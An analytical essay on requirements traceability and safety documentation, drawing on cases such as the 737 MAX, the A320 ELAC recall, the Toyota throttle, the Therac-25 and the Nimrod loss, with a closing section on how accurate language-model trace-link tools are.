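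The first two safety issues the FAA (2021) listed for the 737 MAX were that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and that it reset itself and issued repeated commands. In both accidents the software did what its designers had specified, so these were requirement errors.

The records also fell behind the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing didn't update some certification documents when MCAS changed, and didn't consistently update the two central safety analyses. Nobody adequately reviewed the design assumptions or identified how the change might add to the crew's workload. This is a change error, and if Boeing had linked the MCAS limit to the safety analysis in a traceability tool, the tool would have marked the analysis as suspect when someone changed the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

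The mark would have helped only if a reviewer had opened the analysis and doubted its four-second assumption, which came from FAA guidance. A reviewer who accepted the assumption would have calculated the same 1.1 degrees and cleared the mark. The review team could find no study that supported the guidance, and it traced the three seconds allowed for reaction back to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

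Another part of the analysis could have passed any check of links. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. It took credit for the small chance, 10⁻³, that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range at all, so the failure itself needed a probability of only 10⁻⁴:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The team objected that the 10⁻³ figure comes from guidance on handling tests, where it helps select which conditions to fly. Using it here made the system's target a thousand times easier to meet. A reviewer following links from the hazard to the calculation would find every step present.

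Better records could probably have done more for the FAA than for Boeing's engineers. The agency received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across disconnected groups. The review team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal document for settling how a manufacturer will show that an unusual design complies. The team thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose. One set of links from MCAS to every document that mentioned it would have made the function much easier to understand as a whole.

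But some links were missing because someone had decided they did not apply. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment that flight crews use, so nobody assessed it against that rule. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA group that decides on training was not fully aware of it. Neither decision leaves an empty cell in a trace matrix. The team concluded that regulations cannot anticipate every interaction in a complex aircraft, and "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

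Boeing's 787 is a smaller example of the same problem, in hardware. According to the House Transportation Committee, the FAA set nine special conditions for the aircraft's lithium batteries because no regulations covered them. During certification, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but the agency's managers left the decision to Boeing's own certification staff, who judged that the batteries complied without one. In January 2013, two batteries caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed flawed assumptions by Boeing and inadequate oversight, among other things. After the incidents, the FAA made the container compulsory. Complete trace links from the nine conditions to their evidence would have shown that the original batteries complied.

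### An update that Airbus had to withdraw

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025), an unofficial copy of the official record. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the dive within four or five seconds.

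On 28 November Airbus ordered airlines to remove software version L104 from the ELAC B, one type of a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Its bulletin to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified a vulnerability to solar flares when L104 ran on that type. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions were not affected, so airlines had to return to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for it.

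Airbus describes a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips one bit of stored data from 0 to 1 or back. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything else. SIDC found no burst of solar particles under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than the solar radiation Airbus had publicly named.

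Regulators and investigators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. In Travel Weekly's *Qantas pilot questions Airbus’ explanation for A320 malfunction* (2025), an Airbus spokesman said the company had determined that radiation caused the upset. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the ban on L104 but still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's record uses similar words and describes the investigation as ongoing. French investigators add in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the dive probably occurred while control was switching between two of these computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that lawyers for three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer, contrast this with the solar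 explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since a flipped bit could have triggered the switch or caused the malfunction during it, but nobody has publicly established the sequence.

Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that regulators have published guidance on bit flips for years. Most aircraft systems rely on several independent channels, so that two correct ones outvote a corrupted one. Software can add a second defence. Daniels's team on the Airbus A380 landing gear identified which data were critical and kept three copies of each item, one with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the program could restore it from the others.

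Daniels (2025) guesses that, on the A320, L104 introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not sufficiently protect the data those functions used. He first suggested this in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, where the computer scientist Peter Ladkin said engineers were astonished that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The update was meant to improve safety by protecting against in-flight loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

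If Daniels is right, this was a change error, and one that is hard to catch with a trace matrix. For example, a requirement that the software must protect all critical data against bit flips might link, in L103+, to the code that keeps copies of the data and to a test that corrupts one copy and checks the repair. If engineers then add a function with a new item of critical data in L104 but leave that item off the list of data to be copied, the copying code is unchanged, the old test still passes, and the row is complete. A tool would flag a problem only if someone had linked the new function to the protection requirement, and a person who thought of making that link would probably have protected the data too. An analysis like the one in Daniels's A380 project, which starts from the data and covers the effect of an error in each item, is more likely to find the gap.

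Several companies also shared the work. Thales told Reuters that software outside its responsibility supported the function in question (Hepher). A link from one company's requirement to another company's code is harder to create and check than a link within a single database.

Records helped a great deal once Airbus knew there was a problem. The bulletin lists the affected aircraft by modification number, and the affected computers and their permitted replacements by part number. Airbus went from one incident to a worldwide correction in 29 days. Most of the credit belongs to configuration management, which records the exact version of every part on every aircraft, rather than to links between requirements and tests.

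In October 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. They found that one of the three units supplying air data had sent false spikes in the angle of attack. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could get past the software's filter and make the flight computers push the nose down. The investigators called this a design limitation. It fits best as a requirement error, because the filter worked as its designers intended but they had not considered that pattern of spikes. Someone deriving tests from the requirements would have had no reason to include it. Kevin Sullivan, the captain of that flight, doubts the radiation explanation for the A320, partly because investigators took three years to rule it out for his own aircraft and Airbus settled on it within a month.

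### The disputed Toyota throttle

Unintended acceleration in Toyota cars is the case in which experts disagree most about whether there was a software fault. After years of complaints about cars speeding up on their own, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic system that opens the throttle when the driver presses the pedal. NASA engineers worked for about ten months and read more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011 the two agencies reported finding no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration. The defects NHTSA confirmed were pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them, and it thought that in many other cases the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA warned that the system was too complex to prove harmless, and that finding no electronic cause did not clear it.

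In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs. The software divided its work among tasks, small programs that the processor runs in turn. Barr testified that one task calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran several of the checks meant to catch a runaway throttle. If corrupted memory stopped this task, the throttle could stay open and those checks would stop too.

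Barr also disputed facts on which earlier assessments had relied. Toyota had claimed that the software used at most 41% of its stack, an area of memory that can overflow and corrupt adjacent memory. Barr put the figure at 94%, without counting some functions that call themselves. Toyota had said the processor's memory corrected its own errors, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's did not. He found that Toyota's engineers kept second copies of many critical variables but had missed several. Philip Koopman, a software safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that Toyota had not followed accepted practice for safety-critical software.

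The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. Toyota maintained that the driver was at fault. The mechanism is plausible, and the plaintiffs' experts demonstrated it by deliberately stopping the task in a test car. But no one showed that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, and a software failure of this kind leaves no physical evidence. The mechanism's role in this crash or any other remains unproven, though a civil jury needs only to find it more likely than not.

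If Barr was right about the memory, NASA's conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because engineers who believe that hardware repairs every flipped bit have little reason to investigate what happens when one isn't repaired. Trace records have a different weakness here than in the Boeing cases, since a complete record can contain false entries. Suppose an inspector follows a link from "the stack must not overflow" to a calculation that shows 41%, and another from "memory must tolerate errors" to a statement that the chip corrects them. Both entries support their requirements, but both are false. The inspector could find this out only by measuring the stack and looking up the chip, and a tidy record makes it more tempting to skip those checks.

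If Barr's account is correct, the Camry had at least two kinds of error. The unprotected variables were an implementation error, assuming Toyota intended to protect all of them. Putting the checks inside the task they were supposed to watch was a requirement error, because there was no requirement to keep them separate. If the government's account is correct, the fatal faults were in mats and pedals, and links to code are irrelevant. Either way, the case resembles the A320's, since in both a critic says that engineers protected most of the critical data and overlooked some.

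### A radiation machine with hardly any records

Most recall notices for medical devices are too brief to reveal the state of a manufacturer's design records. In 2024, for example, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until it shut down earlier than the user expected. The FDA's notice lists 224 reported injuries. This looks like a case where an error in a change to one product caused a failure in another, but the notice doesn't show whether anyone had linked the app's behaviour to the pump's battery life.

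The Therac-25 accidents are old but far better documented. Between 1985 and 1987, this radiation therapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) from court documents and correspondence with regulators. AECL had produced very little software documentation during development. In 1986, an FDA official reviewing the company's response noted that software specifications and a software test plan seemed to be missing. The FDA declared the machine defective and approved the company's correction plan only after several revisions.

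Two software faults caused accidents. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and missed corrections made during that time, so it delivered a beam that did not match the screen. The patient was prescribed 180 rads and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000.

The fault behind a later accident in Yakima, Washington, shows how little a test can prove about whether software meets a requirement. The software was supposed to check the turntable's position before allowing the beam, but it skipped the check whenever a counter was zero. The counter increased by one on each pass and was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the button at that moment, the machine fired with the turntable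 in the wrong position.

A trace matrix with a row for "no beam unless the turntable is in position" would have prompted someone to write a test, and AECL apparently had no such matrix. But each run of that test would have had only a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the fault. A tester who ran it ten times would have had about a 4% chance of finding the fault, and would have needed about 765 runs to reach 95%. A programmer reading the code alongside the requirement would have had a better chance, because they could have asked what happens when the counter overflows. The most useful trace link would have been one leading a reviewer from the requirement to those few lines of code.

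An earlier design decision made these bugs fatal. AECL had taken some of the software from older machines, which had separate hardware devices to block a dangerous beam. It left several of those devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Tyler fault was also present in one of the older machines, the Therac-20, where the hardware only blew a fuse. Links from the overdose hazard to each safeguard against it would have shown an engineer that removing the devices left the software as the main protection. Of the six cases, this is the clearest one where even basic records might have saved lives. But AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, so the company could have recorded software as the safeguard and seen no problem.

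### Sorting the cases

| Case | Kind of error | What trace links could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, disagreement alert | Implementation | Led a tester to the words "every aircraft"; no use after Boeing knew |
| 737 MAX, MCAS | Requirement and change | Marked the safety analysis as out of date; shown the FAA the whole function |
| Qantas A330 | Requirement | Probably nothing |
| Airbus A320 | Probably change; investigation open | Little in advance; version records made the correction fast |
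| Toyota Camry | Disputed | Nothing against false entries unless someone checked them |
| Therac-25 | Implementation, and change when AECL removed hardware | Prompted tests and reviews; shown what the hardware had prevented |

The table is weak evidence of how often each kind of error occurs, because well-documented disasters are not a representative sample of software failures. Investigators write long reports when people die, when the manufacturer is famous, or when a court forces a company to open its files, while a pump that gives the wrong dose in one hospital gets only a line in a database.

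The sample is also biased against tracing, because it leaves out every fault that someone caught in time. Suppose a project starts with 100 implementation errors and 10 requirement errors, and tests written from well-linked requirements catch 95 of the implementation errors and one requirement error. Five implementation errors and nine requirement errors reach customers. An investigator who studies the failures will find that 64% come from requirement errors, which the links barely helped to catch, and will not see the 96 errors that the tests removed.

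## How documentation turns into checkbox compliance

Before a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost in 2006, its safety documents already listed the danger, and three organisations let it pass. The aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a very hot pipe. Engineers had listed a fire at that pipe as hazard H73 but left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft later judged it "Tolerable".

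In checkbox compliance, people produce the required documents without doing the work behind them, or without using it. Trace records can be produced this way too.

### A hazard marked "Open"

The Nimrod documents made up a safety case, which regulations had required for military aircraft since September 2002. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how it was produced. BAE Systems, a defence company, did the first two phases of the work and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser.

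Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, with at least one hazard, H73, in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE staff gave the impression that they had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

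*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed.

The open hazard in the Nimrod's file was much like an empty cell in a trace matrix, visible to anyone who looked. Nobody with the power to act had a strong reason to look, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because engineers had added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and a duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

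Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) uses his conclusion to argue that safety cases are crucial, so both critics and defenders of documentation cite the accident. His conclusion is plausible because the danger was physical, and an engineer could have found it by looking into the bay and asking where spilled fuel would go. However, Haddon-Cave already knew which hazard had killed the crew.

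### Effort goes where outsiders can look

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes two things that organisations tend to confuse. Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment or holding a safety meeting. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but Rae and Provan argue that people often do it for other purposes.

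In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave three such purposes. Companies want to demonstrate safety to clients and inspectors, their staff want to show themselves that they care, and somebody has to keep the management system running. Inspectors contribute to the problem without meaning to. They can't watch a crew repairing water pipes by the roadside without the supervisor knowing they are coming, so they ask for the crew's paperwork, and companies then put effort into the paperwork. Provan had seen a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

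The same pressure applies to the infusion pump. An engineer who spends an afternoon asking nurses on a neonatal ward about air bubbles may learn that the 50-microlitre limit is too high for infants, but will have nothing to show an auditor unless somebody writes the conversation down. Spending the afternoon filling in the trace matrix would produce something to show. Even a manager who cares about safety will prefer the matrix when there is an audit next month.

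Direct evidence for this shift of effort is thin. The 2019 paper presents a model, not measurements. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that the safety professionals it observed concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety. These professionals had difficulty influencing the physical conditions of work, and often couldn't name an objective for what they were doing. An ethnography like this describes a workplace closely, but it can't show how common the pattern is or whether anyone got hurt because of it. Provan and Rae also accept that safety work sometimes makes a large difference, but they complain that there is very little evidence about when it does.

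Payment can make documents longer as well as more numerous. Haddon-Cave reported that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices, and he called the impression a heavy report makes the "thud factor". Many of these cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. *Safety Case Development* describes a milder problem, in which the volume of detailed evidence on a large system can obscure the main safety argument even without padding. It adds that, without good tools, only rigorous human review keeps the links between documents consistent. A matrix with thousands of rows has the same weakness, because SRS-112 and the requirement for the start button's colour each get one row.

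### Checking that an entry exists

Auditors could counteract this by reading the documents critically, but they often check only that the documents exist. The problem was known before the Nimrod was lost. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who told the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails". Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

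Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, went through 44 reports on major accidents and collected the passages in which investigators described what an audit could have achieved but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure. For example, some auditors misjudged which threats mattered, let known problems deteriorate, were confused about the purpose of the audit, or looked at paperwork instead of operations. Some missed a threat while praising the company's performance.

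Because accident reports leave out successful audits, these 44 can't show how often audits fail. The study is better evidence of what goes wrong when they do, and its finding about paperwork matches what Haddon-Cave and the rail inquiry heard.

Suppose the pump's record has 1,000 trace links, of which 10% are false because the linked test doesn't verify the requirement. An auditor who only confirms that all 1,000 cells have an entry finds none of the false links, but one who picks 30 links at random and reads the requirement and linked test for each has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one.

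Random checks work badly when false links are rare. An auditor who checks 30 of the 1,000 links at random has a 3% chance of finding the only false one. But if that link is among, say, 40 that belong to the hazards most likely to kill a patient, checking 30 of those 40 at random gives a 75% chance of finding it. The same number of checks is therefore much more useful when someone has first worked out which hazards are dangerous.

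### Unearned confidence and cleared marks

Documents can do worse than waste time. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a written plan or assessment that allows work to begin. For example, a contract may forbid a crew to start digging without a risk assessment. Once the assessment exists, the crew starts, and everybody believes that someone has dealt with the risk. If nobody has, the document has left the company worse off, because without it people might have hesitated. The paper is theoretical and rests on no sample of plans or companies, but the Nimrod case fits it well. Haddon-Cave considered that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security.

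How much a complete traceability matrix should reassure a reviewer depends on how often unsafe products have one too. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a pump is safe before opening its file, and that 95% of safe pumps and 90% of unsafe pumps have a complete matrix. By Bayes' rule, a complete matrix should raise the reviewer's confidence only to 90.5%. An incomplete one should lower it to about 82%, since unsafe pumps have incomplete matrices twice as often. These percentages are invented, but whenever nearly every product has a complete matrix, having one is weak evidence of safety, while a gap is still worth investigating. Reviewers become overconfident if they treat a complete matrix as something only safe products have.

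Presentation also encourages over-confidence. Safety engineers often draw their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes for claims lead down to boxes for evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long. He cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who warned that elaborate coloured charts give both makers and viewers a warm sense of over-confidence. A dashboard showing 98% of trace links in green could easily do the same.

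Such a dashboard also creates a reason to turn the remaining links green. If a manager wants 400 suspect marks cleared by Friday, reviewing the links at five minutes each takes 33 hours, while clearing the marks without review takes a few minutes. The report looks the same either way. The Nimrod team did something similar with H73 when it settled the open hazards by assigning them categories. Nobody seems to have counted how many suspect marks engineers clear without opening the linked items, but many tools log the time of each click, so a company could easily estimate it.

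The same thing happens to accident figures. A field worker told Provan, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." Dekker (2025) argues in *Now playing* that overconfidence in incident-free records encourages people to keep risks secret. Once a number becomes the goal, people can influence it even when they have no control over the risk.

### The FDA separates compliance from quality

In 2011 the FDA published *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, based on its data on device quality and discussions with manufacturers and its own staff. One barrier it identified was that companies, and the agency's own inspections, concentrated on whether a manufacturer met the regulations, which are only a minimum. The FDA then launched the Case for Quality programme to promote practices that improve devices. Under a voluntary scheme that grew out of it, outside appraisers assess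 how well a manufacturer's practices work, and the FDA can consider participation when it plans inspections. Manufacturers that volunteer are probably better than average to begin with, so a good record among them would not show that the scheme works.

FDA states its current view most clearly in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced a version issued in September 2025. The agency asks manufacturers to spend effort and collect evidence in proportion to the consequences of software failure. Software poses a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably compromise device safety.

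One example in the guidance is a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should catch a wrong delivery, so the risk is not high and the manufacturer can do less. If the system also does the checking, the same mistake can reach a patient, so the manufacturer has to do more, even though the system's function is almost the same.

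The FDA also accepts unscripted testing, in which testers choose what to try during the test, for instance by using past failures to guess where errors are likely. Such a tester might well have tried a bubble of 60 microlitres instead of a full millilitre. As evidence, the agency prefers logs and other data generated by the software to paper records and screenshots. Apart from cost, this is sensible because logs are produced as the work is done and are harder to fill in afterwards, just before an audit.

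The guidance doesn't apply to the software inside devices, so it doesn't permit manufacturers to trace a pump's requirements less thoroughly. It replaces only the 2002 guidance's section on production and quality systems, and leaves the advice on tracing device software in place. Still, if documentation can crowd out thinking in production, it can probably do so in device design too.

### Certified companies and their injuries

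The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from studies of management standards, which require companies to write down their procedures, keep records and undergo outside audits. If documentation were only for show, certified companies should be no safer than similar uncertified ones. Researchers have tested this by comparing the two groups before and after certification.

Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 5.0 to 3.6 at certified factories, and from 5.0 to 4.5 at similar uncertified factories over the same years. The rate at the certified factories fell by 28%, but it would presumably have fallen to 4.5 without certification. The effect of certification is therefore the difference between 4.5 and 3.6, a reduction of 20%.

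In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 companies in California. Injury rates declined slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard on which the medical device standard ISO 13485 is based, but total injury costs did not. Certified companies were also more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster.

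OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, dealt with workplace safety directly. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records with US government data on injuries. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer, and certification reduced their injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety management is mostly ritual.

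Evidence that certification reduces injuries calls for caution for two reasons. First, employers record the injuries themselves, and a company that has just earned a safety certificate may become more reluctant to record a sprained wrist. Levine and Toffel's finding that costs did not fall along with injury rates would fit this, since cheap injuries are the easiest to leave out, but it would also fit a real decline in minor injuries. Second, certification involves training, management attention and regular auditor visits as well as documents, and the studies can't show which of these caused any decline.

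The results also concern workplace sprains, burns and falls, which a company can observe every month and use to adjust its procedures. A manufacturer that specified the wrong bubble limit may wait years for the first report of an injured infant, so it has far fewer chances to correct its records from experience.

### What goes missing without documents

Outsiders need a written record to review a project's decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence explains in its guidance that projects use the safety case to submit information to the authorities that approve equipment, and that the safety case should preserve important safety information in a traceable way. Without such a file, an approving authority would have to rely on interviews with engineers, some of whom will have left.

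The Nimrod investigation depended on documents because enemy activity cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The review could still establish that BAE Systems had left H73 open, when the handover meetings took place and who signed. It criticised eight people involved in the safety case, identifying them by their posts. If the ministry had never demanded a safety case, the aircraft would still have crashed, and much less would have come to light about why. The prospect of such exposure may also make people more careful before they sign, though it didn't in this case.

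Legal duties can also make organisations attend to safety when they would otherwise neglect it. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure*, an article by England's health service safety investigators, reports transformative reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail after formal safety management became a regulatory requirement. Those industries also changed their equipment and training over the same decades, so the requirement can't account for all of the improvement. But critics of paperwork have no comparable example of an industry that became very safe without keeping records.

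Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them. The review led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation. The ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its inspectors' guide on safety cases.

### Conditions for a useful record

*Safety Cases* (2020), which considers whether the method faces a crisis, leaves open how far and in what circumstances safety cases meet the needs they should serve. Advice on good records therefore comes mostly from inquiries and experience, not from trials, though the inquiries agree on a good deal.

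The people who run or maintain a system should help write its record, because they know how it behaves and will notice when the record is wrong. Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. Mr Brown, an assistant chief inspector, had told the rail inquiry that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". For the pump, this means involving a nurse before the engineers set the limit.

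In-house authors also have an interest in a favourable answer, so somebody else has to challenge them. QinetiQ had that job on the Nimrod and did not do it. A challenger needs the skill to dispute the assumptions, time to read, and the authority to keep a product off the market while a serious hazard remains open. An open hazard gets attention when it blocks a release, but probably not when the project team can recategorise it without outside approval.

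The wording of the task also affects what reviewers find. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because people who set out to argue that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. A manufacturer can apply this to a trace matrix by asking a reviewer to find a patient whom SRS-112 would harm, instead of asking whether SRS-112 has a design, code and a test. The reviewer might then think of the infants, whereas the matrix already shows whether the design, code and test exist.

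Haddon-Cave also asked for records that are succinct and "document-lite", which is hard to reconcile with standards that require thousands of links. Software can store the links so that nobody has to read them all, and engineers can write a short argument about the few hazards that could kill someone. But people still have to create the links and check that they are correct, and small manufacturers without the expertise may hire the kind of consultants Haddon-Cave warned about.

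## Automated tracing tools and the people who check them

Tools that find trace links automatically could spare small manufacturers the labour and the need for consultants. The latest tools propose links between a product's requirements and its code at little cost. But many of the proposed links are wrong and some true ones are missing, so somebody has to check the result, and experiments suggest that people do this rather badly.

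### From shared words to language models

The oldest tools compare wording. A tool of this kind lists the words in each document, gives each word a weight, and scores every pair of documents by cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of (weight in A × weight in B) over shared words / (length of A × length of B)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Documents with no words in common score 0, and documents that use the same words in the same proportions score 1.

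Suppose a tool has to find the test for SRS-112, the infusion pump's bubble requirement. After the tool drops filler words, the requirement contains "stop, pump, air, bubble". The right test, SYS-58, contains "inject, air, confirm, motor, halts", and a test of something else contains "stop, pump, blocked, tube". If every word has a weight of 1, the right test gets a similarity score of 0.22 and the wrong one gets 0.50. Tools correct for this by giving less weight to words that occur in most documents. If "stop" and "pump" are weighted at 0.2 and the other words stay at 1, the right test scores 0.31 and the wrong one 0.04.

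The match still depends on the single word "air" and would disappear if the tester had written "gas". Newer tools therefore use embeddings. A neural network trained on large amounts of text converts each document into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool compares the lists with the same formula, so "halts" now counts as close to "stop".

In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) describe several other generations of tools, including classifiers that learn from examples of correct links. Projects that need these classifiers usually have few correct links to train them on.

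Language models can trace requirements to code without examples. Typically, an embedding search picks the 20 code files most similar to a requirement, and the model reads each one alongside the requirement and answers whether the two are linked. The search saves money, but the model never reads the files that the search misses. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the search picked up only 59.5% of the true links on average, so no model relying on it could have exceeded that. For example, a feature in tourism software that lets visitors leave feedback on a site involves six files, and the tools found only the two whose wording resembled the requirement. Because newer models can read much longer texts, the researchers also gave GPT-5 each whole program without a search.

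### Why a 1% error rate produces mostly false links

Two measures describe a tool's accuracy. Precision is the share of its proposed links that are true, and recall is the share of all true links that it proposes. A tool that proposed every possible pair would have 100% recall but very low precision.

Take a product with 1,000 requirements and 500 tests. There are 500,000 possible pairs, of which perhaps 2,000 are true links. A tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly accepts just 1% of the other pairs proposes:

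- 0.90 × 2,000 = 1,800 true links
- 0.01 × 498,000 = 4,980 false links

Of the 6,780 proposals, about 27% are true links. To reach 90% precision while finding the same share of true links, the tool could accept only 200 false links, or about one in every 2,500 wrong pairs.

At two minutes per proposal, checking them all takes 226 hours. Checking every pair would take 16,700 hours, but nobody does that, because an engineer who knows the product goes straight to the likely tests. Checking the proposals also does not recover the 200 true links that the tool missed.

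False links are especially damaging when they fill a trace matrix's empty cells, its most useful feature. SRS-118, the blocked-tube requirement, has no test. But with 500 tests and a 1% false-link rate, the tool will propose about five for it anyway. If its errors are independent, the chance that it proposes none is under 1%. The missing test then stays visible only if the checker rejects every proposal.

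The numbers in this paragraph are invented but realistic. Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on iTrust, a public set of healthcare requirements and code in which 1% of pairs are true links. When told to be cautious, GPT-5 found 64% of the links and wrongly accepted about 1.5% of the other pairs, so 30% of the pairs it accepted were true links.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The first four rows of this table are averages that Banerjee and colleagues report for three public sets of requirements and code: iTrust, eTour (tourism) and Dronology (drones). The last two rows come from *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* by Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), who linked general requirements to more detailed ones.

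| Method | Material | Precision | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judges the 20 most similar files | Three public sets | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 reads all the code, with cautious instructions | Three public sets | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 reads all the code, told to prefer false links to missed ones | Three public sets | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Two GPT-5 agents argue for and against links, and a third decides | Three public sets | 24.5% | 71.0% |
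| Gemma 4, text only | Six public sets | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4, text and images | One industrial system | 33.8% | 28.7% |

Automated tracing tools have improved considerably. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) reports that on the iTrust dataset, word matching found 23% of the links with 21% precision, even after researchers had tuned it on the correct answers. GPT-5 found nearly three times as many links, with higher precision. The version tested dates from August 2025 and stronger models have appeared since, so today's best scores are probably higher. However, GPT-5 may have seen these well-known public datasets in its training data, which could have inflated its scores.

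Huang's team got worse results on industrial requirements. These came from a Japanese system whose owners could not send them to an outside service, so the team had to run a smaller model on its own hardware. Medical device companies may well face the same restriction. In 42% of the true links, at least one end was an image, such as a diagram or a workflow, which a text-only tool can't trace. On links between two pieces of text, the method found 36% of the true links in both the public and the industrial material, but precision fell from 41% on the public material to 15% on the industrial. A buyer relying on the public scores would expect to reject about one and a half false links for every true one, but would actually have to reject between five and six.

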